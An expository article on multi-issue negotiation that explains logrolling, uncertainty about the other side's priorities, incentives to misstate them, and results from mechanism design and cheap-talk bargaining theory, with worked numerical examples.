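# Uncertainty about the other side's priorities in negotiation, and its effect on trading concessions

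## How trading concessions across issues works

Most negotiations of any consequence cover several matters at once. A retailer and a supplier have to agree on a price, but also on a delivery date and on who pays for returns. Each such matter is an issue, and a party rarely cares about all the issues equally. How much an issue matters to a party, compared with the other issues, is that party's priority; as a number, it is the issue's weight. Where priorities differ, both parties can come out ahead by trading concessions, each giving way on an issue it values less and gaining on one it values more. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling. (The word comes from the American frontier, where neighbours helped one another move felled timber, and it passed from there to legislators who trade votes.)

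The trade depends on knowing the other side's priorities. *Playing it safe* (Schauer, Majer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a party knows its own priorities but typically has incomplete information about the other side's. A common illustration is a story that *Integrative Negotiation* (Chang, Hwang and Krasa, 2024) credits to a 1925 lecture by the American management thinker Mary Parker Follett. Two sisters each need an orange but have only one between them, so they cut it in half. One needed only the peel and the other only the juice, so each could have had everything she wanted.

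The orange is an extreme case. If peel and juice are two issues, each sister gives up only something she doesn't want, which is rare in real concessions. The orange also differs from an example in Follett's *Constructive Conflict* (1925), drawn from her own experience. Another reader in a small room of the Harvard Library wanted the window open and she wanted it shut, so they opened a window in the empty room next door, which gave him fresh air and kept the north wind off her. They found an option that neither had asked for, without trading anything. Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, calls this bridging and lists it separately from logrolling. Bridging usually requires some knowledge of the interests behind a demand. Logrolling can require less, since it may be enough to know which of the issues already on the table the other side cares about most, without knowing why.

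The familiar alternative to logrolling is compromise, in which the parties meet halfway on every issue, whatever their priorities. Follett thought that people settle most of their controversies this way, but that no one really wants to, because it means giving something up. With either approach, each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if there is no agreement or if a trade it proposes fails. A sensible party turns down any agreement worth less to it than its fallback. The remaining agreements can be compared by their joint gain, which is their total value to both parties, and by their efficiency. An agreement is efficient if no change to it would help one party without hurting the other.

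### A worked example

Suppose A and B must settle two issues, each with three options. A prefers option i on both issues and B prefers option iii on both, so their preferences are opposed on each issue. But A cares more about issue 1 and B cares more about issue 2. Schauer and colleagues use an example with this structure, in which compromise gives each party 36 points and the best trade gives each 44. The values below produce the same totals, but the remaining entries are illustrative.

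| | Option i | Option ii | Option iii |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, issue 1 | 40 | 24 | 8 |
| A, issue 2 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| B, issue 1 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| B, issue 2 | 8 | 24 | 40 |

If the parties compromise on option ii for both issues, each gets 24 + 12 = 36 points. If A instead gets her preferred option on issue 1, which matters more to her, and B gets his on issue 2, which matters more to him, the agreement is (i, iii). Each then gains 16 points on the more important issue and gives up 8 on the other, so both finish with 44. If they trade the wrong way, at (iii, i), each gets their preferred option only on the issue that matters less to them, and both finish with 28, which is worse than compromising.

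Everything so far assumes that B ranks issue 2 first. If he instead ranks issue 1 first, as A does, his values are 8, 24 and 40 on issue 1 and 4, 12 and 20 on issue 2. The next table gives all nine agreements under both assumptions.

| Agreement (issue 1, issue 2) | A | B, ranking issue 2 first | Total | B, ranking issue 1 first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i, i) | 60 | 12 | 72 | 12 | 72 |
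| (i, ii) | 52 | 28 | 80 | 20 | 72 |
| (i, iii) | 44 | 44 | 88 | 28 | 72 |
| (ii, i) | 44 | 20 | 64 | 28 | 72 |
| (ii, ii) | 36 | 36 | 72 | 36 | 72 |
| (ii, iii) | 28 | 52 | 80 | 44 | 72 |
| (iii, i) | 28 | 28 | 56 | 44 | 72 |
| (iii, ii) | 20 | 44 | 64 | 52 | 72 |
| (iii, iii) | 12 | 60 | 72 | 60 | 72 |

If B ranks issue 2 first, compromise is inefficient, because (i, iii) is better for both parties. Five of the nine agreements are efficient, but an efficient agreement can still be unfair, as (i, i) is one of the five and leaves B with 12 points. If B ranks issue 1 first, every agreement totals 72 points, so all nine are efficient and whatever one party gains, the other loses. The proposal (i, iii), worth 44 to B under the first assumption, is now worth 28 to him, and he prefers the compromise. Follett accepted that some conflicts are like this. Cohen (2020), in *A Labor Theory of Negotiation*,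 quotes her example of two sons who both want the old family home.

A's own column is the same in both cases. She knows that moving from ii to iii on issue 2 would lose her 8 points, which is a small concession, but she cannot tell whether B would gain 16 points from it or 8. The agreements (i, iii) and (ii, i) are both worth 44 points to her, but their values to B differ by 24 points if B ranks issue 2 first.

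### When proposing the trade pays

Should A propose (i, iii) anyway? Say that she could have the compromise for certain, and that B accepts the trade only if it beats the compromise for him. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B ranks issue 2 first, and let c be the cost to her of a rejected proposal, after which the two of them compromise as before. With probability p she gains 8 points over compromise. With probability 1 − p she loses c. Her expected gain from proposing is therefore

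8p − (1 − p)c,

and this is positive only if

p > c / (8 + c).

If A loses nothing when B rejects the trade, any chance of success justifies proposing it. If she loses 2 points, she needs to be more than 20% confident of B's ranking, and if she loses 8, more than 50%. The loss, c, may be only time, but B may also learn which issue A cares about and use that against her. In the worst case, the rejection ends the talks, and c is the difference between the compromise and A's fallback. With a fallback of zero, c is 36 points, and A should propose the trade only if she is more than about 82% sure of B's ranking.

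The 8 in the formula is what A would gain from this trade. Suppose her own priorities were closer together, so that the trade gained her only 2 points. If a rejection would still lose her 8 points, she would need 80% confidence to propose the trade, instead of 50%. Uncertainty therefore makes small differences in priority less worth pursuing, even where a trade exists. A negotiator who assumes that the other side's interests are the reverse of her own (the fixed-pie belief) has in effect set p to zero, and will not propose the trade if a rejection would lose her any points.

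Chang and colleagues derive a cutoff of the same form for a related problem. In their model, two parties choose between a status quo with a known total value, w, and an untried alternative whose total value is H if it works and L if it does not. The alternative is worth choosing when the probability that it works exceeds (w − L) / (H − L). Replacing their totals with A's own payoffs (36 for the status quo, 44 for success and 36 − c for failure) gives c / (8 + c). However, Chang and colleagues deliberately leave out private information, so their two parties are equally ignorant and pay to learn together. In the example here, B knows which issue he ranks first. A could ask him, but he may have reasons to misstate the answer.

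The same arithmetic gives the value of a reliable answer. If A could learn B's ranking before speaking, she would propose the trade only when he was going to accept it, and would gain 8p on average without ever losing c. If she has to guess, she gains 8p − (1 − p)c on average by proposing the trade and nothing by staying with the compromise. The value of knowing is the difference between 8p and the better of these two results, which equals the smaller of 8p and (1 − p)c. With c at 8, that is 4 points when p is one half and only 0.8 when p is 0.9. Knowing B's ranking is most valuable when A is close to her break-even point and adds little when she is already nearly sure.

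### Ranking, strength and fallback

So far in the example, the only thing A doesn't know is which issue B ranks first. She may also not know how strongly he prefers it, or what his fallback is. These gaps cause different problems depending on which concession she is considering.

A simple swap fails when negotiators don't know how the other side ranks the issues, as the calculation above shows. Sometimes it is enough for one side to state its priority openly. In one negotiation that Schauer and colleagues transcribed, a party said it had to have its best option on one issue, and the other promptly agreed, on condition that it got its own way on another.

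Once A has the ranking right, an even swap such as (i, iii) can survive a good deal of ignorance about strength. Suppose the step from ii to iii on issue 2 is worth 10 points to B and not 16. He still gives up 8 on issue 1, so he is 2 points ahead and should accept. The trouble starts when A asks for more in return. Let her add a request on some third issue that would cost B 4 points. If the step on issue 2 is worth 16 to him, he is still 4 ahead and can agree. If it is worth 10, the enlarged package leaves him 2 points worse off than compromise and he refuses, although A was right about what he values most. Packages that exchange one large concession for several small ones need an estimate of the weights. (The even swap gets by without one partly because option ii sits exactly halfway on both issues, a convenience that real negotiations may not offer.)

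Strength raises a second problem, which is whether A's points can be compared with B's. To decide whether he likes a swap, B only has to compare his own gain on one issue with his own loss on another. If all his values were multiplied by ten, he would make the same choices, but every total in the table would change. Judging efficiency therefore requires only each party's own comparisons, while calculating joint gain requires a common scale. Cohen traces how negotiation theorists have handled this. Richard Walton and Robert McKersie, in their 1965 book on labour negotiations, granted that comparisons between persons are impossible in theory but observed that most people make them every day, using empathy, analogy and stereotyping. Two decades later, David Lax and James Sebenius advised negotiators to put a price on what they want by asking how much they would pay for it. In laboratory studies,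 the experimenter assigns the points, which mostly removes the difficulty. Outside the laboratory, any claim that one agreement has a higher joint gain than another involves converting both parties' values to a common scale in some such way.

Of the things A may not know about B, economists have studied his fallback the longest. Chang and colleagues quote William Stanley Jevons, who in 1879 described bargaining as a buyer's attempt to discover the lowest price the seller would take while hiding the highest he himself would give. Follett describes a similar case from a wage dispute in Massachusetts. The lowest-paid women in the industry earned about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40, which left the employers no closer to knowing what the women really thought they ought to have. This kind of ignorance mainly affects how much a party must concede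 in total. If the B who ranks issue 2 first has a fallback of 40, he refuses the compromise, which is worth 36 to him, but accepts the trade, which is worth 44. Logrolling then produces a deal where meeting halfway would have failed. If his fallback is 48, he refuses the trade as well. Only (ii, iii) or (iii, iii) will satisfy him, and A, who would get 28 or 12, may prefer her own fallback. A sees the same refusal of (i, iii) from a B with a good fallback as from a B who ranks issue 1 first, so she may misread it. If she does, she will start rearranging her concessions across the issues when she should have offered more, or the reverse.

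A may also give way on the issue she thinks B values most without asking for anything immediately, hoping to gain trust or something in return later. If she moves issue 2 from the compromise to option iii, she loses 8 points. B gains 16 if she is right about his priorities, but only 8 if he ranks issue 1 first. If she instead wrongly believes that B cares most about issue 1 and gives way there, she loses 16 points and he gains 8. If B is equally generous and equally mistaken about her priorities, he gives way on issue 2, and they end up at (iii, i) with 28 points each.

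Such a gift is risky even if A knows B's ranking, because she must also judge whether he gains more from it than she loses, and that depends on how strong his preference is. Rowe (2004), in a teaching note for negotiation students, describes very happy marriages as working on this principle, with each partner giving in whenever something matters more to the other. Most negotiators don't have the years that spouses have to learn what matters to each other. CSQ's *Learn How to Negotiate Using Logrolling* also mentions reactive devaluation, the tendency to want a thing less once it is available, so even a well-chosen concession may please B less than A had reason to expect. If B's fallback is below 36, he would have signed the compromise anyway, and any return on A's 8 points has to come from his gratitude.

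A also learns little about B's priorities by making a one-sided concession. B has no reason to turn it down, whether it is worth 16 points to him or 8. He would turn down a trade that was bad for him, and A would learn something from the refusal.

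## Theory: why the other side may hide or misstate its priorities

The simplest way for A to learn which issue matters more to B is to ask him. If he answers truthfully and she believes him, they can go straight to (i, iii) and take 44 points each. But she also learns which concession she can charge him for. Suppose they can add a cash payment to the deal, and a unit of cash is worth one point to each of them. The trade gives B 8 points more than compromise does. Once A knows this, she can demand the trade plus a payment of 7. That leaves A with 51 points and B with 37, still more than the 36 he gets from compromise. If A discloses her priorities instead, B can do the same to her.

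*The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* applies David Lax and James Sebenius's idea of the negotiator's dilemma to priorities. A party that discloses its priorities helps to create value, but exposes itself to a counterpart who wants to claim as much of that value as possible. Concealing them is safer, but may leave less value to claim. In *Three Tips for Building Goodwill During Negotiations*, Lax and Sebenius suggest sharing information in a way that encourages the other side to reveal some of its own. This helps if the other side answers truthfully, but it may have reason not to.

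### Claiming the wrong priority

Suppose B cares most about issue 2 but tells A that he cares most about issue 1. He first demands option iii on both issues, then offers to accept the midpoint on issue 1 if A gives him option iii on issue 2. If his claim were true, he would lose 16 points by this concession, but he loses only 8. The agreement, (ii, iii), gives B 52 points and A 28. Compared with the honest trade, B gains 8 points and A loses 16, so the total falls from 88 to 80.

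A accepts this only if her fallback is below 28. If she can hold out for the compromise, which is worth 36 to her, she should refuse. Even then, the lie does some harm because it hides the better trade from her. That trade would not exist if B really ranked issue 1 first.

The lie can also backfire on B. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, warn that a bargainer who pretends to value highly whatever the other side values highly may end up with "the lion's share of the wrong one". In the table, the wrong one is issue 1. A gets 28 points from either (ii, iii) or the reversed trade, (iii, i), and B's stated priorities make both worth 44 to him. So if A is willing to accept the first, she may offer the second instead, and B cannot object without revealing his lie. But (iii, i) is actually worth only 28 to him. If A settles on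 (ii, iii) with probability q and on (iii, i) otherwise, B's lie earns him 28 + 24q points on average, which is more than the 44 he gets from honesty only if q is above two thirds.

A might lie too, and say that issue 2 matters most to her. If each party then trades on the other's word, they agree on (iii, i) and get 28 points each. Suppose that a lie always succeeds against an honest opponent, so that a lying A would get (i, ii), worth 52 to her and 28 to B. Lying then never leaves a party worse off than telling the truth, because it earns 52 instead of 44 against an honest opponent, and both choices earn 28 against a liar. If both parties reason this way and lie, they get 28 each instead of the 44 each they would have got by being honest.

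Misleading offers can also delay the talks. Bac (2001), in *On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations*, models bargainers who can either try to create value or make misleading offers to claim existing value. The early rounds may then end in an impasse, and bargainers tend to put more effort into creating value as the deadline approaches.

### Making honesty worth B's while

A can protect herself by fixing the outcome of each answer in advance. Suppose the rule is that B gets his way on whichever issue he names as his top priority, and A gets hers on the other. Whichever issue B ranks first, he gets 44 points by telling the truth and 28 by lying. The rule is incentive compatible, meaning that no party gains by misreporting its preferences, and the agreement it produces is efficient in both cases.

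Pratt and Zeckhauser studied what is lost when an agreement must give a party a reason to report its preferences honestly. In the simplest version of their model, two parties divide a stock of goods, with no money involved. Only one of them, the informed party, learns which of two states holds, and the state determines his preferences. The other party's preferences are known and are the same in both states. Before the informed party learns the state, the two agree on a rule that assigns a division of the goods to each state he might report. Nobody can check the report. Pratt and Zeckhauser leave out haggling by assuming that the parties choose the best available rule on average, with some fixed weight on each party's interests. Any loss that remains therefore comes from the need to keep the informed party honest.

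Their example is a stock of food and athletic supplies. In state 1, the informed party badly wants both but somewhat prefers the athletic supplies. In state 2, he prefers the food but doesn't care much about either. The ideal rule would give him almost everything in state 1 and very little in state 2, so he would always report state 1.

The rule therefore has to make reporting state 1 less rewarding and reporting state 2 more rewarding, until an informed party in state 2 is just willing to admit it. Holding back one good when he reports state 1 usually deters lying with less loss than giving him less of everything and keeping each division efficient. The good to hold back is the one a liar values most relative to its value to someone telling the truth.

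In symbols, let x be the informed party's shares of the goods when he reports state 1, and y his shares when he reports state 2. Let u be his utility, v the other party's, λ the weight on the other party's interests, and q the probability of state 2 divided by that of state 1. The best rule maximises

u(x, 1) + q·u(y, 2) + λ[v(x) + q·v(y)]

subject to the incentive constraint

u(y, 2) ≥ u(x, 2),

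which requires that in state 2 he does at least as well by telling the truth. When the constraint binds, the shares x must satisfy, for every good i,

uᵢ(x, 1) + λvᵢ(x) − μuᵢ(x, 2) = 0.

Here uᵢ is the value to the informed party of a little more of good i in his share, vᵢ is the resulting change in the other party's utility (a negative number), and μ measures how much is lost by imposing the constraint. Without the last term, this would be the ordinary condition for an efficient division. The last term counts against any good that a liar would want. It leaves the division efficient only if uᵢ(x, 1)/uᵢ(x, 2) is the same for every good, which Pratt and Zeckhauser treat as a very special case. The division for state 2 stays efficient, but favours the informed party more than the ideal rule would.

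Pratt and Zeckhauser's numerical example has two goods, two equally likely states and λ = 0.8. In state 1, a division is efficient if the informed party gets the same share of both goods. In state 2, if he gets a share s of good 1, he should get s/(2 − s) of good 2. For example, if he gets half of good 1, he should get a third of good 2. Pratt and Zeckhauser show the solution as points on a graph. One can calculate approximate figures for these points using utility functions that give the same efficient divisions: x₁^0.4 · x₂^0.4 for the informed party in state 1, x₁^0.2 · x₂^0.1 for him in state 2, and (1 − x₁)^0.4 · (1 − x₂)^0.4 for the other party.

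| Informed party's report | His shares under the ideal rule | His shares under the best honest rule |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 75% of good 1, 75% of good 2 | 45% of good 1, 49% of good 2 |
| State 2 | 37% of good 1, 23% of good 2 | 53% of good 1, 36% of good 2 |

Under the ideal rule, an informed party in state 2 would lie to get 75% of everything. Under the honest rule, he is indifferent between the two divisions, so he may as well tell the truth. But an honest report of state 1 now leads to unequal shares, even though both parties would be slightly better off if he had about 47% of each good. With these functions, this deliberate distortion is small. The larger loss is that he gets less than half of the goods in the state where he wants them badly.

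After an honest report of state 1, both parties know that they could improve on the agreed division. But if the informed party expects them to renegotiate to 47% of each good, he will falsely report state 1 when the true state is 2, because in state 2 he values 47% of each slightly more than the 53% and 36% he gets for honesty. The chance to renegotiate thus removes the deterrent to lying, and the parties have to fall back on a rule that is worse for them on average. The best rule therefore requires a binding commitment not to renegotiate, which is hard to arrange because two parties who both want to change a contract can usually do so.

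When both parties have private information, Pratt and Zeckhauser find that the best rule usually distorts the division in every state. They suggest that professors sometimes end up with lighter teaching loads than they would have accepted and lower pay than they would have liked. They also mention ways to reduce the distortion. A rule can attach a lottery to the report of state 1, if the informed party dislikes risk much more in state 2. If the parties deal repeatedly, the rule can limit how often he may report state 1. It can also charge him for the report in something whose value to him doesn't depend on the state, such as money or, failing that, an hour of washing dishes. With such charges the division could be efficient, but some parties might then prefer not to take part.

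### What money can fix

Voluntary participation is at the centre of the best-known result on bargaining with private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller with a single indivisible object and one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to himself, but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within some range. The ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure that a sale is worthwhile. Both parties are neutral towards risk and value money in the same way whether or not they have the object. Under these assumptions, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can have all of the following properties:

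- the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more;
- neither party gains by misreporting its value;
- each party, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as by staying away;
- nobody outside the bargain puts in money.

Results about procedures that require honest reports also cover ordinary haggling, in which people bluff, because of what economists call the revelation principle. Take any procedure in which each party follows its best strategy, bluffs included. A broker could instead ask both parties for their true values, work out how each would have bluffed, and impose the outcome those bluffs would have produced. Neither party would gain by lying to the broker, since he already bluffs for them as well as they could themselves. So if no honest procedure is efficient, no form of haggling is either.

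Suppose the broker wants honest reports and so makes each party's price independent of its own report. The buyer pays the value that the seller reports, and the seller receives the value that the buyer reports. Neither can improve the price by lying. But in every worthwhile sale the buyer's value exceeds the seller's, so the broker loses an amount equal to the whole gain from the trade. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, he loses 1/6 on average, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no efficient procedure can work with a smaller subsidy. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, similarly explain that each party must receive a reward for revealing its value, and the gains from trade are too small to cover both rewards.

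Without a subsidy, the best procedure for this case produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. In one such procedure, both name a price at the same time, and the object sells at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at 0.30 asks for 0.45 and a buyer who values it at 0.50 offers about 0.42, so no sale takes place, although both would have gained from a sale at 0.40. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the parties still realise about 84% of the possible gains.

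The theorem depends on its assumptions about the possible values and about people's attitudes to money. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale, and nobody has a reason to lie. Garratt and Pycia show that efficient trade is also often possible when people dislike risk or are willing to pay more as they get richer. In one of their examples, both parties put the object and all their money into a single pot, and each wins the pot with a probability equal to their share of the money. Given the preferences in that example, the outcome is efficient, neither party expects to lose, and neither has to report anything they could lie about. Few people would sell a house this way, but the example shows that private information alone doesn't make efficient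 trade impossible.

The theorem concerns how much a party values one thing, which is close to the question of its fallback. Because it covers only one issue, it cannot describe a mistake by A or B about which issue the other ranks first. If A and B bargained over each issue separately and for money, and B's values could lie anywhere in a range, the theorem would apply to each bargain. That would not mean they must fail when they negotiate the issues together, because combining issues changes what each party can gain by lying.

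Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend the question to two different assets. Each party privately knows what each asset is worth to it alone and what the two are worth together. The parties can pay each other, but again nobody outside contributes, and either can walk away with what it already owns. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the two separate values added up, and substitutes if it is worth less. Whether an efficient procedure can exist depends on who owns what at the start:

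| | One party owns both assets | Each party owns one asset |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Impossible | Possible |
| Substitutes | Possible | Impossible |

Figueroa and Skreta call this pattern a misalignment principle, because efficiency is possible only where the starting ownership doesn't suit the assets. Complements are worth more together, so if one party already owns both, the parties only have to decide whether to trade the pair, and efficiency is again impossible. If each owns one, either can gain a great deal by completing the pair. Suppose that neither of two neighbouring plots can be worth more than 10 to its owner, but that the two together are worth over 20 to one of the neighbours. He can then pay the other 10, the most her plot could be worth to her, and still gain.

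When two assets are substitutes, the second adds less value than it would have alone. If each party owns one, neither will usually pay enough to cover the loss the other might claim from giving up its asset. But a party that owns both may be glad to get rid of one. This last result requires that owning both can be a burden, as with patents that carry maintenance fees, and that the owner can't discard an asset at no cost.

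In the table, "possible" means that an efficient procedure exists for some probability distributions of the parties' values, and "impossible" means that none exists for any distribution. The pattern changes if the two assets are identical. Efficiency can then be possible when each party owns one asset, but never when one party owns both. For negotiators, what each side owns at the start is its fallback, so these results matter most where the value of one issue depends on how the parties settle another. In the table for A and B, the values add up, so the issues are neither complements nor substitutes.

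### When a ranking can be believed

All of these procedures rely on a rule that the parties commit to in advance. Most negotiators can only make what economists call cheap talk, which is statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that the other side cannot check. On a single issue, cheap talk conveys little when the speaker always wants a bigger concession, because he will say the issue is vital to him whether it is or not.

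A ranking of two issues is harder to exaggerate, because a negotiator who says that one matters more to him also admits that the other matters less. If the other side responds by conceding on the first and holding firm on the second, the negotiator has good reason to rank them truthfully. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2002), in *Credible Comparisons in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, found that the party who receives an offer can credibly say which issue matters more to him if the parties bargain over the issues as a bundle, even when their interests are directly opposed on every issue. The other side can then concede more on that issue, which makes agreement more likely. Chakraborty and Harbaugh published an article on the subject the following year, *Cheap talk comparisons in multi-issue bargaining*.

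Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that a negotiator will lie about his priorities if the parties bargain over the issues separately. A shopping example shows one reason. A buyer values one good at 10 and another at 6, and the seller will charge 8 for whichever he says he values more and 5 for the other. If he tells the truth, he buys both and gains 2 + 1 = 3. If he lies, he buys only the first good, for 5, and gains 5. If the seller offers the goods only as a pair, the buyer pays 13 whatever he says, so lying gains him nothing.

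Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, work out the conditions more generally, for an expert who advises a decision maker. In slides on the same work, they use the example of a professor who wants all her students hired. An employer hires only students whose expected quality is above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The employer ignores praise for a single student, because the professor would praise anyone, and hires nobody because the average is 0.5. But if she ranks two students, the better one has an expected quality of 2/3 and gets the job. Reversing the ranking would get the weaker student hired instead, and she prefers to place the stronger one.

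The ranking is credible because both sides want more for the student who deserves more, although they disagree about how much any student should get. In a negotiation, B must gain more from a concession on the issue he ranks first, and A must be willing to concede more on that issue. The basic result also assumes that the issues are otherwise alike, so neither side has a separate reason to favour one. It still holds when the differences are small but can fail when they are large, for example if the professor has a favourite student or a stock analyst earns more by promoting a particular share.

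In the example of A and B, such a difference made B's lie profitable. A loses 16 points for each step she concedes on issue 1, but only 8 on issue 2. When B said that issue 1 mattered most to him, she gave him only the midpoint there and made up for it with all of issue 2, which was what he really wanted. Had she answered with (iii, i), he would have ended up with 16 points fewer than if he had told the truth. A ranking is therefore most believable when the listener will act on it directly, and less so when the speaker can predict that she will try to compensate him in some other way.

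Even an honest ranking leaves out how strong the preference is, so A still has to guess how much she can ask for in return. Guessing is easier when there are many issues, because an issue's place in a long ranking is a good indication of its value. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that if the values are independent and drawn from the same distribution, a complete ranking comes close to full disclosure as the number of issues grows. Differences between the issues also matter less in a long list, since some issues will be similar enough to compare honestly.

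Bundling can also make talk less informative, however. *Informational loss in bundled bargaining* models a proposer who negotiates with legislators over an ideological question and the division of a surplus. Bundling the two lets the proposer offer legislators a larger share of the surplus in return for support on the ideological question. But the legislators may reveal less about their views than they would if the two were negotiated separately, and the loss of information can be large enough to leave the proposer worse off.

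## Package bargaining with private values: theory and laboratory tests

Haggling over a single object cannot always be efficient, and a party that discloses its priorities may get a worse deal as a result. Bargaining over several issues at once can avoid both problems if the parties know how much they could gain in total, even if they don't know which issues the gain would come from. Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016), in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, proved this for parties who can pay each other and make package offers, which cover several issues at once.

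### Four rugs and a price list

Their main example has a seller, Alice, and a buyer, Bob, who bargain over four rugs. Each rug is an issue with two possible outcomes, sold or unsold. Alice values a rug at either 0 or 8, and Bob values it at either 2 or 10. Each of the four possible pairs of values occurs exactly once. Alice and Bob both know this, but each knows only their own value for any particular rug. One possible case is the following:

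| | Rug 1 | Rug 2 | Rug 3 | Rug 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Alice | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Value to Bob | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Joint gain from a sale | 2 | 10 | −6 | 2 |

The efficient agreement is to sell rugs 1, 2 and 4, for a joint gain of 14. Alice can work out this total in advance, because it doesn't depend on which rug has which pair of values. She also knows she should sell rugs 1 and 2, which are worth nothing to her. But she should sell only one of the other two, and she can't tell which of them Bob values at 10.

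Suppose she wants half of the total. She can name a price for every possible package, equal to what its rugs are worth to her plus 7. These are six of the fifteen packages:

| Package | Alice's price | Value to Bob | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug 2 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Rugs 1 and 2 | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Rugs 2 and 4 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Rugs 1, 2 and 3 | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| Rugs 1, 2 and 4 | 15 | 22 | 7 |
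| All four | 23 | 24 | 1 |

Bob does best with rugs 1, 2 and 4. Alice gains exactly 7 from any package and Bob keeps the rest, so he wants the package with the largest joint gain. Alice learns from his choice that he prefers rug 4 to rug 3, but by then she has committed to her prices and can't use the information to raise them.

The list reveals Alice's values too, since she charges nothing extra for rug 1. Bob could refuse it and make a list of his own. Jackson and colleagues assume that the parties take turns to make offers and that both lose by waiting. They prove that in every equilibrium the parties agree immediately and realise the whole gain. Both parties know that there is 14 to share, so if they were heading for a worse agreement, either could propose one that gave both more. They also prove that the split depends only on the parties' patience and on who goes first. If a gain loses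 a tenth of its value with each round of waiting, Alice opens by demanding about 7.4 and Bob accepts the remaining 6.6.

A full price list soon becomes unmanageable, since 20 rugs can form more than a million packages. Alice can instead state what each rug is worth to her and how much she wants to gain, and leave Bob to choose the rugs and calculate the price. With four rugs, she needs only two offers. *Negotiation as the Art of the Deal*, a set of slides by Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2018), uses the same example with larger numbers. The seller offers two packages of three goods at the same price, which here would be rugs 1, 2 and 3 for 15, or rugs 1, 2 and 4 for 15.

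The argument also applies to decisions that aren't sales. Jackson and colleagues describe two people choosing which household projects to pay for. Each project costs 6 and is worth either 0 or 8 to each person, so the possible joint gains are 10, 2 and 0, the same as for a rug. A full price list works even if the value of one issue depends on how the parties settle another. Figueroa and Skreta found that efficiency in that situation depends on who owns what at the start, but the parties in their model don't know the total.

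### Why separate prices fail

Now suppose Alice has to price each rug separately, and Bob can buy whichever rugs he likes. To sell both rugs 1 and 2 in the first round, she can't charge more than 2 for either, because Bob values one of them at only 2 and she doesn't know which.

Jackson and colleagues isolate the problem with a two-rug example. Both rugs are worth nothing to Alice, and Bob values one at 2 and the other at 10, so the joint gain is always 12 and both parties know that both rugs should change hands. If Alice wants half of the gain, she might ask for 3 per rug. Bob then buys only the rug he values at 10, because that gains him 7 and buying both would gain him 6. Alice gets 3 and still has the other rug. She would have got 6 if she could have offered both as a package.

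Pricing both rugs at 2 would earn her only 4. She can do better by charging a high price, selling Bob the rug he values more, and selling him the other one later. Jackson and colleagues show that this guarantees her at least 5, so in every equilibrium at least one rug remains unsold after the first round. In this example the parties lose only time, and the loss may be small if the rounds are close together.

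The losses from bargaining over a single rug can also be small. If all four pairs of values are equally likely, the best possible procedure produces a sale every time the gain is 10 and five times out of six when the gain is 2. Even with this procedure, the parties lose about 5% of the possible gain, and actual haggling over separate prices may lose more.

### Limiting what the parties can report

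Jackson and Sonnenschein had proposed a different solution, called a linking mechanism, in 2007. Each party reports its value for every issue, but it must report each value as often as that value is expected to occur. In the rug example, Alice has to report exactly two 0s and two 8s, and Bob exactly two 2s and two 10s. They then trade every rug for which Bob's reported value exceeds Alice's, for a fixed total price of 15.

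A seller with one rug can always claim to value it highly. Under the linking mechanism, Alice can only exaggerate the value of one rug by understating the value of another. Suppose she reports 8 for rug 1 and 0 for rug 3, when her true values are the reverse, and Bob is honest. He then buys rugs 2, 3 and 4 for 15. Those rugs are worth 16 to Alice, so she loses 1, whereas she would have gained 7 by reporting truthfully. If Bob's values were different, she might still have gained 7 by lying, but never more. An honest ranking of two issues is credible for a similar reason.

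With many independent issues, the actual frequencies will be close to the expected ones, and the mechanism is nearly efficient. But someone has to know those frequencies and impose the rule. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a person rarely exists, and that a mechanism designed for one set of values and probabilities may perform very differently if the real ones differ slightly. With their price lists, the parties need to know only the total, and no one needs to know the frequencies.

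### When the total is uncertain

Alice and Bob know the total exactly only because the example makes each pair of values occur once. If the values for each rug were independent, with every pair equally likely, the joint gain from four rugs would still average 14, but with a standard deviation of 7.7. With 100 rugs, it would average 350 with a standard deviation of 38, or about 11% of the average. The total therefore becomes more predictable relative to its size as the number of issues grows, although Alice knows no more about any single rug.

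For this case, Jackson and colleagues study a simpler form of bargaining. A party first states how many of its issues have each value and how much it wants to gain, and the details follow once the other side accepts. With enough independent issues, the parties almost always agree in the first round and realise nearly all the possible gain. The loss per issue falls almost in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of issues.

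The proof also has to assume that each party occasionally makes an offer by mistake. Without this assumption, even a tiny doubt can lead to delay. Suppose that Bob values a single rug at 10, and that Alice almost certainly values it at 8 but has a very small chance of valuing it at 0. They should trade at once, since they lose a fifth of the gain with each round of waiting. Yet there is an equilibrium in which Alice asks for 10, Bob refuses, and she accepts his offer of 9 in the next round. She doesn't ask for 9 immediately because Bob would treat any opening price except 10 as proof that the rug is worth nothing to her, and would then pay no more than 5. If people sometimes name a price by mistake, Bob has no reason to conclude so much from one offer. Jackson and colleagues consider the problem a weakness in the tools of game theory and doubt that it occurs in real bargaining.

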